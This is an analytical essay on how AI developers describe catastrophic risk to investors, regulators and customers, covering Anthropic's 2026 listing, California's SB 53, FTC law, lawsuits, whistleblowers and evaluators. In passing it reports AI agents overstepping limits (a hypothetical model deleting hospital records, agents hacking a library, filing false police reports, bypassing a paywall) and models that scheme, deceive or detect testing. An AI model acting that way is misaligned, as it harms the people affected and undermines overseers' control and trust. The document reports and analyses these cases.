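The choice of valuation makes a modest difference. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts the company's value at around $1.5 trillion, and The Paypers gives $1.8 trillion, including shares that staff and others have a right to receive. These valuations would raise the percentage from 13% to 15% or 18%. For a parent company worth $4 trillion, it would be 40%. A company like Alphabet therefore gives a weaker signal about its AI work but has more to lose from a catastrophe.

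All of these are upper limits because they assume that the disaster wipes out the company. Courts might not hold it responsible, or many victims might be unable to prove who had harmed them. Investors would also have to estimate the risk correctly.

The gap affects what shareholders want the company to do. A safety measure that cost $20 billion and removed the 1% risk would save the world $100 billion in expected harm but save shareholders at most $13 billion, so the company's market value should fall by at least $7 billion if it adopts the measure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets its directors weigh the public's interests against those of shareholders, so they could adopt the measure anyway. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's models were safe. In a case like this one, the share price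 would give him an incentive to break that promise.

One objection is that many shareholders are diversified. A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies would lose far more than its stake in Anthropic in a $10 trillion disaster, so it might vote for the safety measure. This is a good reason to listen to such funds, but their wider losses have little effect on Anthropic's share price. A fund that sold its Anthropic shares would still suffer the damage to its other holdings, so that damage does not make the Anthropic shares worth less to it.

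The same arithmetic limits the punishment for hiding the risk. If investors believed the danger was zero and then learned it was 1%, they should mark the company down by about 1%, or roughly a dollar on a share that closed its first day at $97.17. They might well mark it down further for the dishonesty, since a company that hid one thing may have hidden others. But the extra fall would reflect doubts about the company's future profits, not the harm to people who own no shares.

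### One day in November

On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed federal rules for frontier AI, and Anthropic's shares jumped. News outlets linked the two, as in *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* (Nitzberg, 2026). Investors may have welcomed the rules, perhaps because they would slow Anthropic's rivals, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did.

Even the reported size of the rise depends on the time of publication. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO's Federal AI Proposal* (2026) gave a closing price of $102.32, but the article appeared at 1:27 p.m. in New York, more than two hours before trading ended. The shares closed 16% higher at $106.45, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks*.

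Other AI companies' shares also rose that day, as investors returned to the sector after a sell-off. Alphabet gained more than 7% and the computing firm CoreWeave almost 9%. SpaceX rose more than 3%, but a report of a possible merger with Tesla had come out over the weekend, which shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of AI news on a larger group's share price.

Anthropic's share price had been swinging widely before Amodei published anything. It fell 8.5% on its second day of trading, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic and Nvidia shares jump in premarket trading as AI stocks rebound*. The following week it dropped below the $83 offer price, then recovered to about $92 by Friday 27 November. finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026) described Monday's rise as part of that rebound.

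An economist would try to isolate the essay's effect by subtracting the movement expected without it. The Nasdaq index gained 1.45% on 30 November. If Anthropic's shares normally move twice as much as the index, the market's rise accounts for 2.9 points of their 16% gain, leaving 13.1. If the standard deviation of their unexplained daily moves is 8%, a move of at least 13.1% in either direction would happen by chance about one day in ten. Subtracting instead the roughly 8% that Alphabet and CoreWeave gained leaves about 8%, and a move at least that large would happen about one day in three. The factor of two and the 8% standard deviation are both assumptions, because Anthropic had traded for only six days before the essay, too few to estimate either.

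Even a much larger unexplained rise would not show what investors were reacting to. In the same essay, Amodei proposed outside testing, giving the government power to block models, and limits on using new models to build better ones. He also discussed Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run. Investors might have approved of the proposed rules, expected Congress to ignore them, or taken his alarm as a sign of how capable the next model would be. EconoTimes was right to caution that the timing did not establish a cause.

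The day's rise added nearly $200 billion to the value of Anthropic's outstanding shares. That is about 15 times shareholders' $13 billion expected loss from the hypothetical $10 trillion disaster, so investors could have completely changed their minds about that risk without a visible effect on the price.

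## AI safety statutes and consumer protection law

The hospital whose patient records Tarnwell's model deleted cannot sue under securities law because it owns no shares. Two other bodies of law might help victims in its position. AI safety statutes, mostly passed since 2024, require developers to publish some facts about dangerous models and report other facts to officials. Consumer protection law is much older and bans misleading claims to customers about any product.

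### What developers must publish and report

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act is similar. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to disclose more to officials than to the public.

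| Law | Developers must publish | Officials receive in confidence | False statements forbidden | Enforcer and maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report on each new model that summarises tests for catastrophic risk | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months, and critical incidents within 15 days | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, or whether it follows its framework | Attorney General, $1 million per violation |
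| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Summaries of catastrophic risk, normally every three months, and critical incidents within 72 hours | Materially false or misleading reports to officials | Attorney General, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | A summary of the training data | Technical documents on request, and serious incidents involving the most powerful models | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the European Commission's requests for information | European Commission, 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

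The New York duties in the table come from Pao and colleagues, and the penalties from Governor Kathy Hochul's December 2025 announcement. Both states also require a developer to warn the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The European penalty is by far the largest. If OpenAI takes in $35 billion in 2026, as it told investors to expect, a 3% fine would be about $1 billion, roughly a thousand times California's maximum for one violation. But the AI Act's penalty for misleading information covers only information given to the Commission, so a developer could answer the Commission's questions accurately and exaggerate to everyone else without breaching that provision.

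Connecticut's SB 5, which requires the quarterly risk summaries for officers and directors, also has rules on hiring decisions and labels for synthetic content.

### California's ban on false statements

SB 53 comes closest to a general rule against telling different audiences different things about catastrophic risk. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about such risks or how they manage them. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their safety frameworks. The ban covers "a statement" without specifying an audience, so on its face it applies to podcasts and lobbying letters as well as system cards.

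Under SB 53, the Attorney General does not have to show that an investor relied on a developer's statement or that a share price fell. The statute addresses deaths, injuries and property damage, and leaves shareholders' losses to other laws. A loss in the value of equity does not count as property damage in determining whether a risk is catastrophic.

SB 53 gives a developer a defence if its statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. This makes it stricter than Rule 10b-5, the general securities fraud rule, and more forgiving than Section 11, which covers registration statements. If a team sincerely believed a figure but had never checked it, the company might be liable under SB 53 even though investors could not prove scienter under Rule 10b-5. SB 53 would probably excuse a careful team's spreadsheet error, which Section 11 would not.

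Legislators added this defence late. An analysis by the California Legislature lists it among amendments that also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and moved risk assessments of internally used models from public documents to confidential summaries.

Suppose Tarnwell is a large frontier developer and its limit of 10 unauthorised runs is part of the framework SB 53 requires. The chief executive's claim that the model "passed all our internal safety tests" would then be a false statement about compliance, which the ban covers whether or not the shares move. The lobbyists' private claim that testing keeps such models off the market may be unlawful too, although shareholders probably could not sue over it. Tarnwell would also have violated SB 53 by releasing the model, because the statute requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

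The ban is narrow in other ways. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A false claim about a model's everyday reliability would usually fall outside the ban. Although the ban covers smaller frontier developers, the penalty clause mentions only large ones.

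The definition of a critical safety incident is even narrower, because most of its categories require actual harm, such as death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The exception is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Many of the break-ins disclosed in 2026 therefore probably fell outside the reporting duty.

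SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. A developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Disclosing a redaction is better than omitting the information silently because readers can see that something is missing, though the redaction may have an innocent explanation.

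Some critics worry that SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk will make developers say less. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, includes the objection that a company can comply by not talking about the risk. This is a fair objection to the ban on its own, especially for interviews and essays, which no law requires. SB 53 limits the problem by requiring large developers to summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results when they release a new model.

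### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity as a precaution. Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated the new law, SB 53. It argued that OpenAI's safety framework required safeguards for a model at that level against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

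OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only when a model had both high cyber ability and long-range autonomy, meaning it could pursue a goal unaided for a long time. It believed the model lacked this autonomy. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that had campaigned for SB 53, did not think the wording was ambiguous. Fortune reported that month that California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

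The dispute involves two separate duties, one to follow the framework and one to describe that compliance accurately. If OpenAI wrongly told the public that it had followed its framework, it could argue that it had read the framework reasonably and in good faith. The statute contains no matching exception for a developer that fails to follow its framework, so OpenAI could still be liable for the release even if an honest misreading excused its statements about it.

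Under either kind of law, the developer writes the standard that a court will apply. A company that expects penalties for breaking its promises has a reason to make fewer promises or word them loosely. SB 53 requires developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to their frameworks. This should make it harder to weaken a promise quietly, but it does not stop a company from writing a weak promise in the first place.

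### Misleading customers

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. Under a policy the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted in 1983, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect a consumer's decision about a product. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

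Companies also need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. In 2025 the FTC accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising the tool as 98% accurate when independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text. Workado settled and agreed not to make such claims without evidence. A frontier developer that advertised a model as "99% safe" could face the same demand for evidence. A claim such as "our safest model yet" might be harder to challenge if the company had tested its earlier models less.

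Section 5 covers different claims from SB 53 because deception depends on what matters to a customer. A hospital choosing office software cares a great deal about whether the software deletes files, but it may not care whether the developer assessed the model's ability to help design a virus, even though the public has good reason to. The FTC would have a strong case over Tarnwell's claim that its model "operates only within authorised tasks", since a reasonable customer could take it to mean that the model does only what users ask.

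The FTC applies a broad standard but has limited enforcement powers. It can order a company to stop making a deceptive claim, but it usually cannot fine the company for a first one unless the company also broke a specific rule or an earlier order. In 2021 the Supreme Court removed the FTC's main way of seeking consumer refunds directly in federal court. Private customers cannot sue under Section 5.

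The FTC can demand records that outsiders never see. Pao and colleagues describe how the agency used this power in a September 2025 inquiry into companion chatbots to find out what companies had told users and parents about their products' negative effects. It did not accuse any company of an offence. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters a separate, industry-wide inquiry that includes Anthropic and OpenAI. This inquiry is not evidence that either company misled anyone.

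California's Unfair Competition Law gives private parties a larger role. It bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. A practice can be fraudulent under the law if it is likely to deceive reasonable members of the public, even unintentionally. The state can seek court orders and civil penalties, as the California Attorney General explained in an unrelated complaint against Hyundai. Private plaintiffs can get a court order to stop the practice and recover money the company took from them, but not damages. The hospital might therefore recover what it paid for Tarnwell's model, but it would need another claim, such as breach of contract, to recover the cost of rebuilding its records.

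Consumer protection law can also apply to statements outside advertisements. In 1998 Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued Nike over press releases and letters defending conditions at its suppliers' factories. Nike argued that free-speech law protected the statements as part of a public debate. In 2002 California's Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that they were commercial speech, because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to an audience that included buyers. Nike later settled the case for $1.5 million. An AI developer's essay about its own safety testing might count as commercial speech for the same reason, though its predictions about the future of AI probably would not.

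Kasky could not bring that suit today. Since 2004, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice, and Kasky did not claim that Nike had harmed him. Someone who has only noticed that a developer told customers one thing and regulators another therefore has no claim.

Paying customers have had some success against Anthropic in a proposed class action over how much use its expensive Claude subscriptions allow. Anthropic argued that its terms clearly referred to extra use *per session*, according to Mealey's *Claude Usage Advertising Isn't Deceptive* (2026). Under such terms, a plan can allow five times as much use in each session without allowing five times as much in a month. In November a federal magistrate judge narrowed the case but let it continue, finding the advertising "plausibly misleading", according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude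 Usage Rates*. The judge has not decided whether the advertising misled anyone.

Private plaintiffs might also try to enforce SB 53 indirectly through the Unfair Competition Law, whose ban on "unlawful" practices lets them base a claim on the violation of another statute. In 2013, California's Supreme Court allowed such a claim against Bank of America over a federal disclosure law that private parties could not enforce directly. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, but the statute also provides that it does not limit remedies under existing law. A customer who lost money could argue that this provision lets them seek a court order, while a developer would argue that legislators wanted only the Attorney General to enforce the statute.

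Other states have similar consumer laws. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs alleges that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT and released it carelessly, leading to harms that include suicides and help given to mass shooters. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida sued in June and in September asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI responded that it had paused training its most capable models and that safety policies should apply to the whole industry. Eight more states sued the company in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others.

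### A lawsuit that believes the warnings

On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco's Superior Court under the Unfair Competition Law. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and Public Citizen, which announced the case in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026).

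Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes the companies at length and uses their executives' warnings about bioweapons, cyberattacks and extinction as admissions. The plaintiffs do not base their case on accusing the companies of lying. After summarising the warnings, they write that "unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong". They argue that a company that knows its product may cause a catastrophe, and has no reliable way to control it, should not be allowed to make a more powerful version.

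The plaintiffs are therefore challenging the companies' conduct, which they allege created a public nuisance, a harm to the health or property of the community at large. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, they cite incidents in which AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, sent a false report to Philadelphia's police and got around a paywall to reach vote data in Georgia. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, reads the complaint as relying mainly on the law's bans on unlawful and unfair practices.

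According to Hetzscholdt, the plaintiffs want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best ones on the day of the filing. They also want to stop AI systems from autonomously carrying out or directing research into more capable AI. He finds their evidence of safety problems substantial but thinks they will struggle to get such a sweeping order. He objects that they equate not fully understanding a system with being unable to control it, when people manage the risks of aircraft and medicines without being able to predict everything about them.

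Before the court considers that argument, the groups will have to show that they lost money or property. They claim the companies' models forced them to divert resources from other work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. In a 2023 case that a doctors' association brought against the insurer Aetna, California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss, but only if the organisation spent the resources countering a threat to its existing mission, not preparing a lawsuit.

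The suit shows how one audience can use a statement made to another. On 10 November Anthropic filed an amended S-1 that repeated its warning about uninsurable catastrophes. Two days later the plaintiffs quoted the warning to a court as evidence that Anthropic should stop. A company's lawyers might conclude that it should warn people less, which would hurt everyone who relies on those warnings. But Anthropic could not safely have told investors that no such risk existed, because they could sue it for concealing a danger it knew about.

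Matthew Platkin, the lawyer who filed the complaint, argues that the companies "must match their rhetoric with action", according to Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*. Consistent statements would not answer that charge, because a developer that described the danger equally frankly to every audience would, if anything, strengthen the plaintiffs' evidence.

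Meta declined to comment when the groups filed the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. The latest coverage, Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (18 November 2026), reported no ruling.

### xAI's free-speech challenge

Developers can also argue that the Constitution protects them from forced disclosure. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish where their training data came from, when they collected it, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law forced it to speak against its will and to give away trade secrets.

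On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to Pao and colleagues, he reasoned that consumers could use the information to judge a model's quality and reliability. He did not finally decide whether the law is constitutional, and by June xAI was appealing his refusal.

US courts are more tolerant of laws that make a business disclose plain facts about its product than of laws that make it express a view, and this distinction matters for the AI safety statutes. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for Elon Musk's social media company X against a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The court thought the law probably compelled X to take positions on controversial subjects. A test score in a system card looks more like a plain fact, but a developer could argue that deciding which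 risks are catastrophic, and how likely they are, is closer to an opinion.

The constitutional protection of speech may limit SB 53's ban on false statements. The Constitution does not protect misleading advertising, but it can protect other lies. The Supreme Court ruled so in 2012, in a case about a man who had falsely claimed to have a military medal. The Attorney General would therefore have a stronger case against a false claim in a system card that customers rely on than against one in a political essay or a letter to legislators.

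### Two accounts that nobody has to compare

None of these laws requires officials to check a developer's confidential reports against what it tells the public. SB 53 requires California's emergency services office to review incident reports and to restrict the summaries about internal use to staff who need them. The public cannot obtain the reports or the summaries through a records request. From January 2027 the office must publish an annual report on incidents, but the information will be anonymised and combined, so readers will not be able to match an incident to a company's system card.

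Officials in California, New York and Brussels could compare a developer's claims to investors, regulators and the public on their own initiative, and the FTC could demand the records it needs to do the same. They will probably do this after a scandal, when they already suspect a problem. No official is responsible for checking, although in Tarnwell's case one person could find the contradiction online in an afternoon.

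## Insiders, outside evaluators and reputation

People other than officials might also catch Tarnwell's contradiction. An employee could report it, an evaluator working inside the company could spot it, campaigners could publicise it, and investors could refuse to buy.

| Who | What they can see | What prompts them to act | What it can cost the developer | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Internal results, drafts and messages | Conscience, a grievance or a reward | Investigations, fines, bad press | They risk their pay, and the law protects only some disclosures |
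| Outside evaluators | Whatever the developer lets them see | Nothing, if they are already inside | Staff time, security risks, delayed releases | The developer may choose them and control what they publish |
| Trackers and scorecards | Public documents and answers to questionnaires | A new statement or a new edition | A low grade or an embarrassing quotation | They rarely see internal evidence |
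| Campaigns | Public documents and leaks | A moment of attention, such as a listing | Recruits, customers, political goodwill | The developer can ignore them |
| Investors | Filings and private briefings | A share sale or a vote | Capital | They may welcome the risk, or be unable to sell |

### What employees may report

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed, and the company released former staff from the promise. That July, according to the Washington Post, whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for whistleblowing. OpenAI replied that its policy protected lawful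 disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. No penalty appears to have followed.

The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which since 2011 has barred anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell the agency about a possible securities violation. A company can break the rule with a contract it never enforces. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a confidentiality form, although the SEC knew of no employee the form had stopped from reporting. The rule also covers private companies such as Monolith Resources, an energy firm that paid $225,000 in 2023 because its severance agreements made staff give up whistleblower awards.

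Those awards are 10–30% of what the SEC collects when penalties exceed $1 million. If one of Tarnwell's testers reported the false claim on the earnings call and Tarnwell paid $5 million, she would receive between $500,000 and $1.5 million. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the statute behind the awards protects people from retaliation only if they have gone to the SEC, so she would take a risk by telling her manager first. An older law also protects staff who complain to a manager, but it mainly covers listed companies. Anthropic's employees therefore gained a protection in November that OpenAI's generally lack.

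Securities rules do little for an employee whose evidence concerns danger to the public rather than fraud on investors. California's SB 53 fills part of this gap. A developer may not punish an employee for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But these protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A sales engineer who found the same evidence would have to rely on more general employment law, and SB 53 does not protect anyone who goes to a journalist or a customer.

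*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post, relays an allegation that Anthropic put concealed non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements. According to the allegation, Anthropic backed down only after OpenAI drew criticism for its own restrictive agreements.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a post on X. The post had more than 115 million views when Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, interviewed him for Axios. He had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt.

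One criticism is that Coxon disclosed a forecast rather than a hidden fact, and this is largely right. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His most concrete observation was that models detect when people are testing them, which Anthropic had reported in a system card a year earlier. Nothing he described shows that the company concealed from one audience what it told another.

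The shares Coxon gave up are some evidence that such warnings are more than advertising. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he criticised OpenAI too, so that interest hardly explains what he did. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026), a hostile opinion piece, cites reports that a communications firm sought interviews for him. The campaign may therefore have been less spontaneous than it looked, but he could still have been sincere, since people with sincere beliefs also hire publicists.

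His post contained no new facts but still had a political effect. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that lawmakers who rarely join debates about AI responded, and that the reaction was broader than to earlier warnings from staff. The companies treated the post as an opportunity to highlight their own safety work shortly before they hoped to sell shares, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026).

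### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator with access to a developer's internal systems can check the developer's claims without waiting for someone to resign. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving third-party evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. At Tarnwell, such an evaluator could have compared the April test results with the chief executive's script before the earnings call.

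Anthropic has since repeated the commitment to investors and tried to extend it to its competitors. Its draft federal bill would require developers to let independent evaluators review their models routinely, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the government could ask a court to block a dangerous model if an independent evaluator's assessment supported the request (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

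There is less public evidence of evaluators at work. In late October, Mowshowitz (2026) was still writing in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* about "the quest for embedded evaluators". The nearest thing to a result is METR's November finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, but that does not by itself show that METR had staff inside the company. The finding also agreed with Anthropic's position that the company had not yet crossed its threshold of a doubling, so it does not show whether METR would have been free to publish a finding of three times as fast.

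An evaluator's contract determines whether it may publish findings that contradict the company, and past arrangements have varied. In August 2025 METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required the right to review and approve its report on GPT-5. Anthropic itself disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that the evaluator Apollo Research had recommended against releasing an early version of the model because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic had already changed the model by then, so the admission did less damage to its reputation than it would have before the fix. Mowshowitz records that METR has also publicly questioned the methodology of risk reports.

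Evaluators can therefore sometimes criticise the companies that give them access. But if a company can veto a report, readers cannot tell whether an evaluator that agrees with the company holds that view or could not have published any other. The company can also decline to invite a harsh evaluator back.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

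An auditor of internal controls normally checks whether a company follows its own procedures. Tarnwell might have had an excellent procedure for counting unauthorised runs and passed its audit in the same month its chief executive misdescribed the count to shareholders. To catch that, the auditor would need instructions to read the company's public statements too.

### Trackers and scorecards

ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* pairs what AI companies and their leaders say with what they do. A September 2025 version contained eight different pairs about Anthropic and OpenAI, one of them printed twice.

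Four of the eight pairs compare a general warning or a call for regulation with lobbying on a particular law. These are fair challenges, but as with Tarnwell's testimony and lobbying, the two positions may differ only in emphasis. A fifth pair compares Anthropic's reported promise not to advance the state of the art with its release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it advertised as outperforming rival models. That would be a broken promise rather than a conflict between statements. A sixth concerns OpenAI's change of plan about its non-profit structure.

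Only the last two compare one statement about AI's effects with another, and both are weak. They begin with Altman's remark that the worst outcome would be "lights out for all of us". ControlAI contrasts this with a later claim that AGI will change the world less than people think, but a worst case can differ from an expected outcome without contradicting it. ControlAI then reports that Altman's worst fear had become "industry impacts". He told senators in 2023 that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world", so the paraphrase makes his answer sound much milder than it was.

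The collection is useful as a list of leads, but its entries are brief paraphrases. It includes no selection criteria, so readers cannot tell how many consistent statements ControlAI left out.

Scorecards apply the same questions to every company, which makes them fairer. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index in which an expert panel grades developers on 35 indicators, using public documents and a questionnaire. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, in the December 2025 edition. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered a newer assessment in July, with comments from Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder. The French developer Mistral objected that the assessment's method penalises open models, because customers decide which safety controls to add to them.

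The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose about their models, data and safeguards. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40. Part of the drop may reflect changes to the questions rather than growing secrecy.

Neither index tests whether a company's statements are consistent with each other. Tarnwell would earn credit for publishing a limit on unauthorised runs and more credit for publishing its 1.4% result, and a scorer could award both without noticing that the result exceeds the limit.

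### The MisAnthropic statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, at least 80 researchers, executives and academics accused the company of this kind of double talk in *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement is three sentences long and ends by saying that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories include the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and several Fields medallists.

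The statement cites no evidence, but the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, supplied some separately. The Center announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had "joined" a coalition in signing the statement. It later wrote in its newsletter, *AISN #86*, that it had led the effort and that more than 1,000 people had signed. Both accounts can be true, but they give different impressions of whose statement it was.

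The signatories object that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while trying to achieve it first. The S-1 is good evidence that Anthropic is trying to achieve it. Mint reports that Anthropic told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and the Center for AI Safety quotes the company's claim that faster development is "strengthening our leadership position". Tegmark told The National, in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), that Anthropic's leaders warn of extinction in public but boast to prospective investors "in private". The S-1 was public by then, so it shows a difference in emphasis between two public accounts rather than a claim made in secret.

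Anthropic has been accused of quietly weakening its pledges. It did drop its promise to pause, but it did so openly, publishing the new policy and defending it. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) reports the company's argument that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told TIME that the change was not a U-turn. Anthropic also committed to publish risk reports every three to six months and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. The charge of weakening is still well supported, since a promise to keep up with rivals is worth little if the rivals are careless.

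The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic resisted SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act and a bill called the AEGIS Act, and that it privately favoured letting federal law override state law. Exame replies that the record is more complicated, because Anthropic cautiously accepted the amended SB 1047 and publicly backed SB 53. The Decoder reported that SB 53 already included whistleblower protections when Anthropic backed it. The Center answers that Anthropic supports rules it can already meet.

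The leaked draft bill is the best evidence for the part about federal law. Anthropic had shared it with a few congressional offices before the press obtained it. Cimino wrote that since 2024 the company had wanted Congress to override state AI safety law only in return for a very strong federal standard, and that the draft left whistleblower laws, child protection and liability to the states. Mowshowitz thought the standard in the draft was too weak to meet that condition. If he is right, Anthropic proposed a weaker standard to those offices than it had told the public it would require. Cimino acknowledged that the section on state law needed changes to match the company's framework.

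**Using safety as a brand.** Anthropic presents itself as unusually careful, and this probably helps it, but a company can profit from a reputation it deserves. Whether Anthropic deserves its reputation depends on whether the other charges are true, and on how one judges a developer that may be safer than its rivals and still not safe enough.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. On the day of the listing, Amodei wrote that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure" over safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He restated a promise but did not answer the specific charges.

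Some of the signatories have interests of their own. Dellinger (2026) notes in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* that one co-founded xAI, and that another, Guillaume Verdon, wants faster AI development and mainly fears that Anthropic will lock rivals into safety requirements. The leaders of ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute also signed, so some of the people who score Anthropic also campaign against it.

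Other critics did not take part. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert found the wording too strong, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, claimed that many safety groups agreed in private but feared for their funding. He did not name the groups, so outsiders cannot check this. The worry is plausible, though, because Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and many safety groups could hope to receive some of the money. The listing may therefore have made some of Anthropic's best-informed critics more dependent on the company.

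### The Comptroller's letter

New York City Comptroller Mark Levine, who oversees the city's pension funds, wrote to Amodei on 15 October. According to Boursorama's *Risques de l'IA*, he urged Anthropic to suspend its IPO until it had dealt with the problems of safety, governance and pace it had itself described. Levine appealed to consistency, since Amodei had asked the industry to slow down and press reports said the draft prospectus mentioned existential risks. In a passage quoted by Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*, he wrote that prudence "should not only be shown with respect to the pace of the frontier" but also in the timing of a share sale.

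Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to the Reuters report that CNA ran as *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*. Anthropic published its S-1 eleven days later.

Levine had little power to make Anthropic wait. The city's funds had about $7 million of exposure to the company out of $330 billion (roughly 0.002%). That amount would rise after a listing, because the funds track share indices such as the Russell 3000 and would buy Anthropic automatically once it joined them, so he could not threaten to stay away. He also could not expect to outvote the management, because the founders hold a special class of shares that thezvi expects will let them largely run the company indefinitely.

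Objecting as a group may not help investors much either. In May, Levine and the heads of two other public pension systems, which together managed more than $1 trillion, objected to SpaceX's proposed governance (NYC Comptroller, 2026), but the company went public less than a month later.

### Did reputation affect the price?

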